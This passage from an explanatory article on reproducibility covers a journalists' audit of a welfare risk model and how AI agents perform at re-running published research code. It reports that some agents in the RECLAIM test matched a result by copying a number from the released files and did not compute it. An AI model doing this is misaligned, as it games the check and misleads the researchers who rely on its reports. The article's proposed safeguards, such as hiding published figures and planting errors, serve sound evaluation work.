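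The exact figures deserve some caution, partly because the journalists set the high-risk threshold from the training data, where scores were higher than among recipients in general. When they gave everybody the profile of a migrant mother, 26 percent were above this threshold, but nearly half were above their estimate of the real one. In artificial data they made as a check, men were slightly more likely to be flagged than women until the journalists held the other variables constant. They also tested only the version from 2020 and 2021, and the city retrained the model every year. Lighthouse Reports has put its scripts and related data on GitHub, so others can re-run the journalists' work.

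### AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the mechanical work of a re-run. In CORE-Bench, a test based on 90 papers, an agent has to run the released code and answer questions about the output. In 2024 the best agent got 21 percent of the hardest tasks right. By December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had got 95 percent right, after the organisers corrected errors in the marking. The organisers chose papers whose code they knew would run, so the test doesn't measure how agents cope with packages that never worked.

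Success rates are far lower without that selection. In the *PaperDoctor* experiments of 2026, only 11 percent of the planned runs reproduced the number in the paper, though not every mismatch was the system's fault. An agent can also match a result without computing it, as some did in the *RECLAIM* test by copying a number from the released files.

Agents may be worse than people at noticing that a result that looks correct is wrong. In a 2024 experiment by the Institute for Replication, people working without AI reproduced results about as often as people who used it, and found more of the serious errors. The AI in that experiment is now very old, so the gap may well have closed. But the instruction matters as much as the model. An agent or a person told to reproduce the random forest's AUC from Muchlinski's new files would have got 0.91 and reported success.

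It is therefore better to give an agent two separate jobs. The first is to run the code without access to the published figures or the stored outputs, so that it cannot copy them. The second is to point to the line of code that rules out each of the eight types of leakage. A person can check those lines much faster than the whole program.

Outsiders can also test the agent before they trust it by adding errors to a copy of the package, such as duplicate rows or a variable that gives away the outcome, and checking whether the agent reports them. If it misses an error they planted, it would probably also miss one that the authors made.
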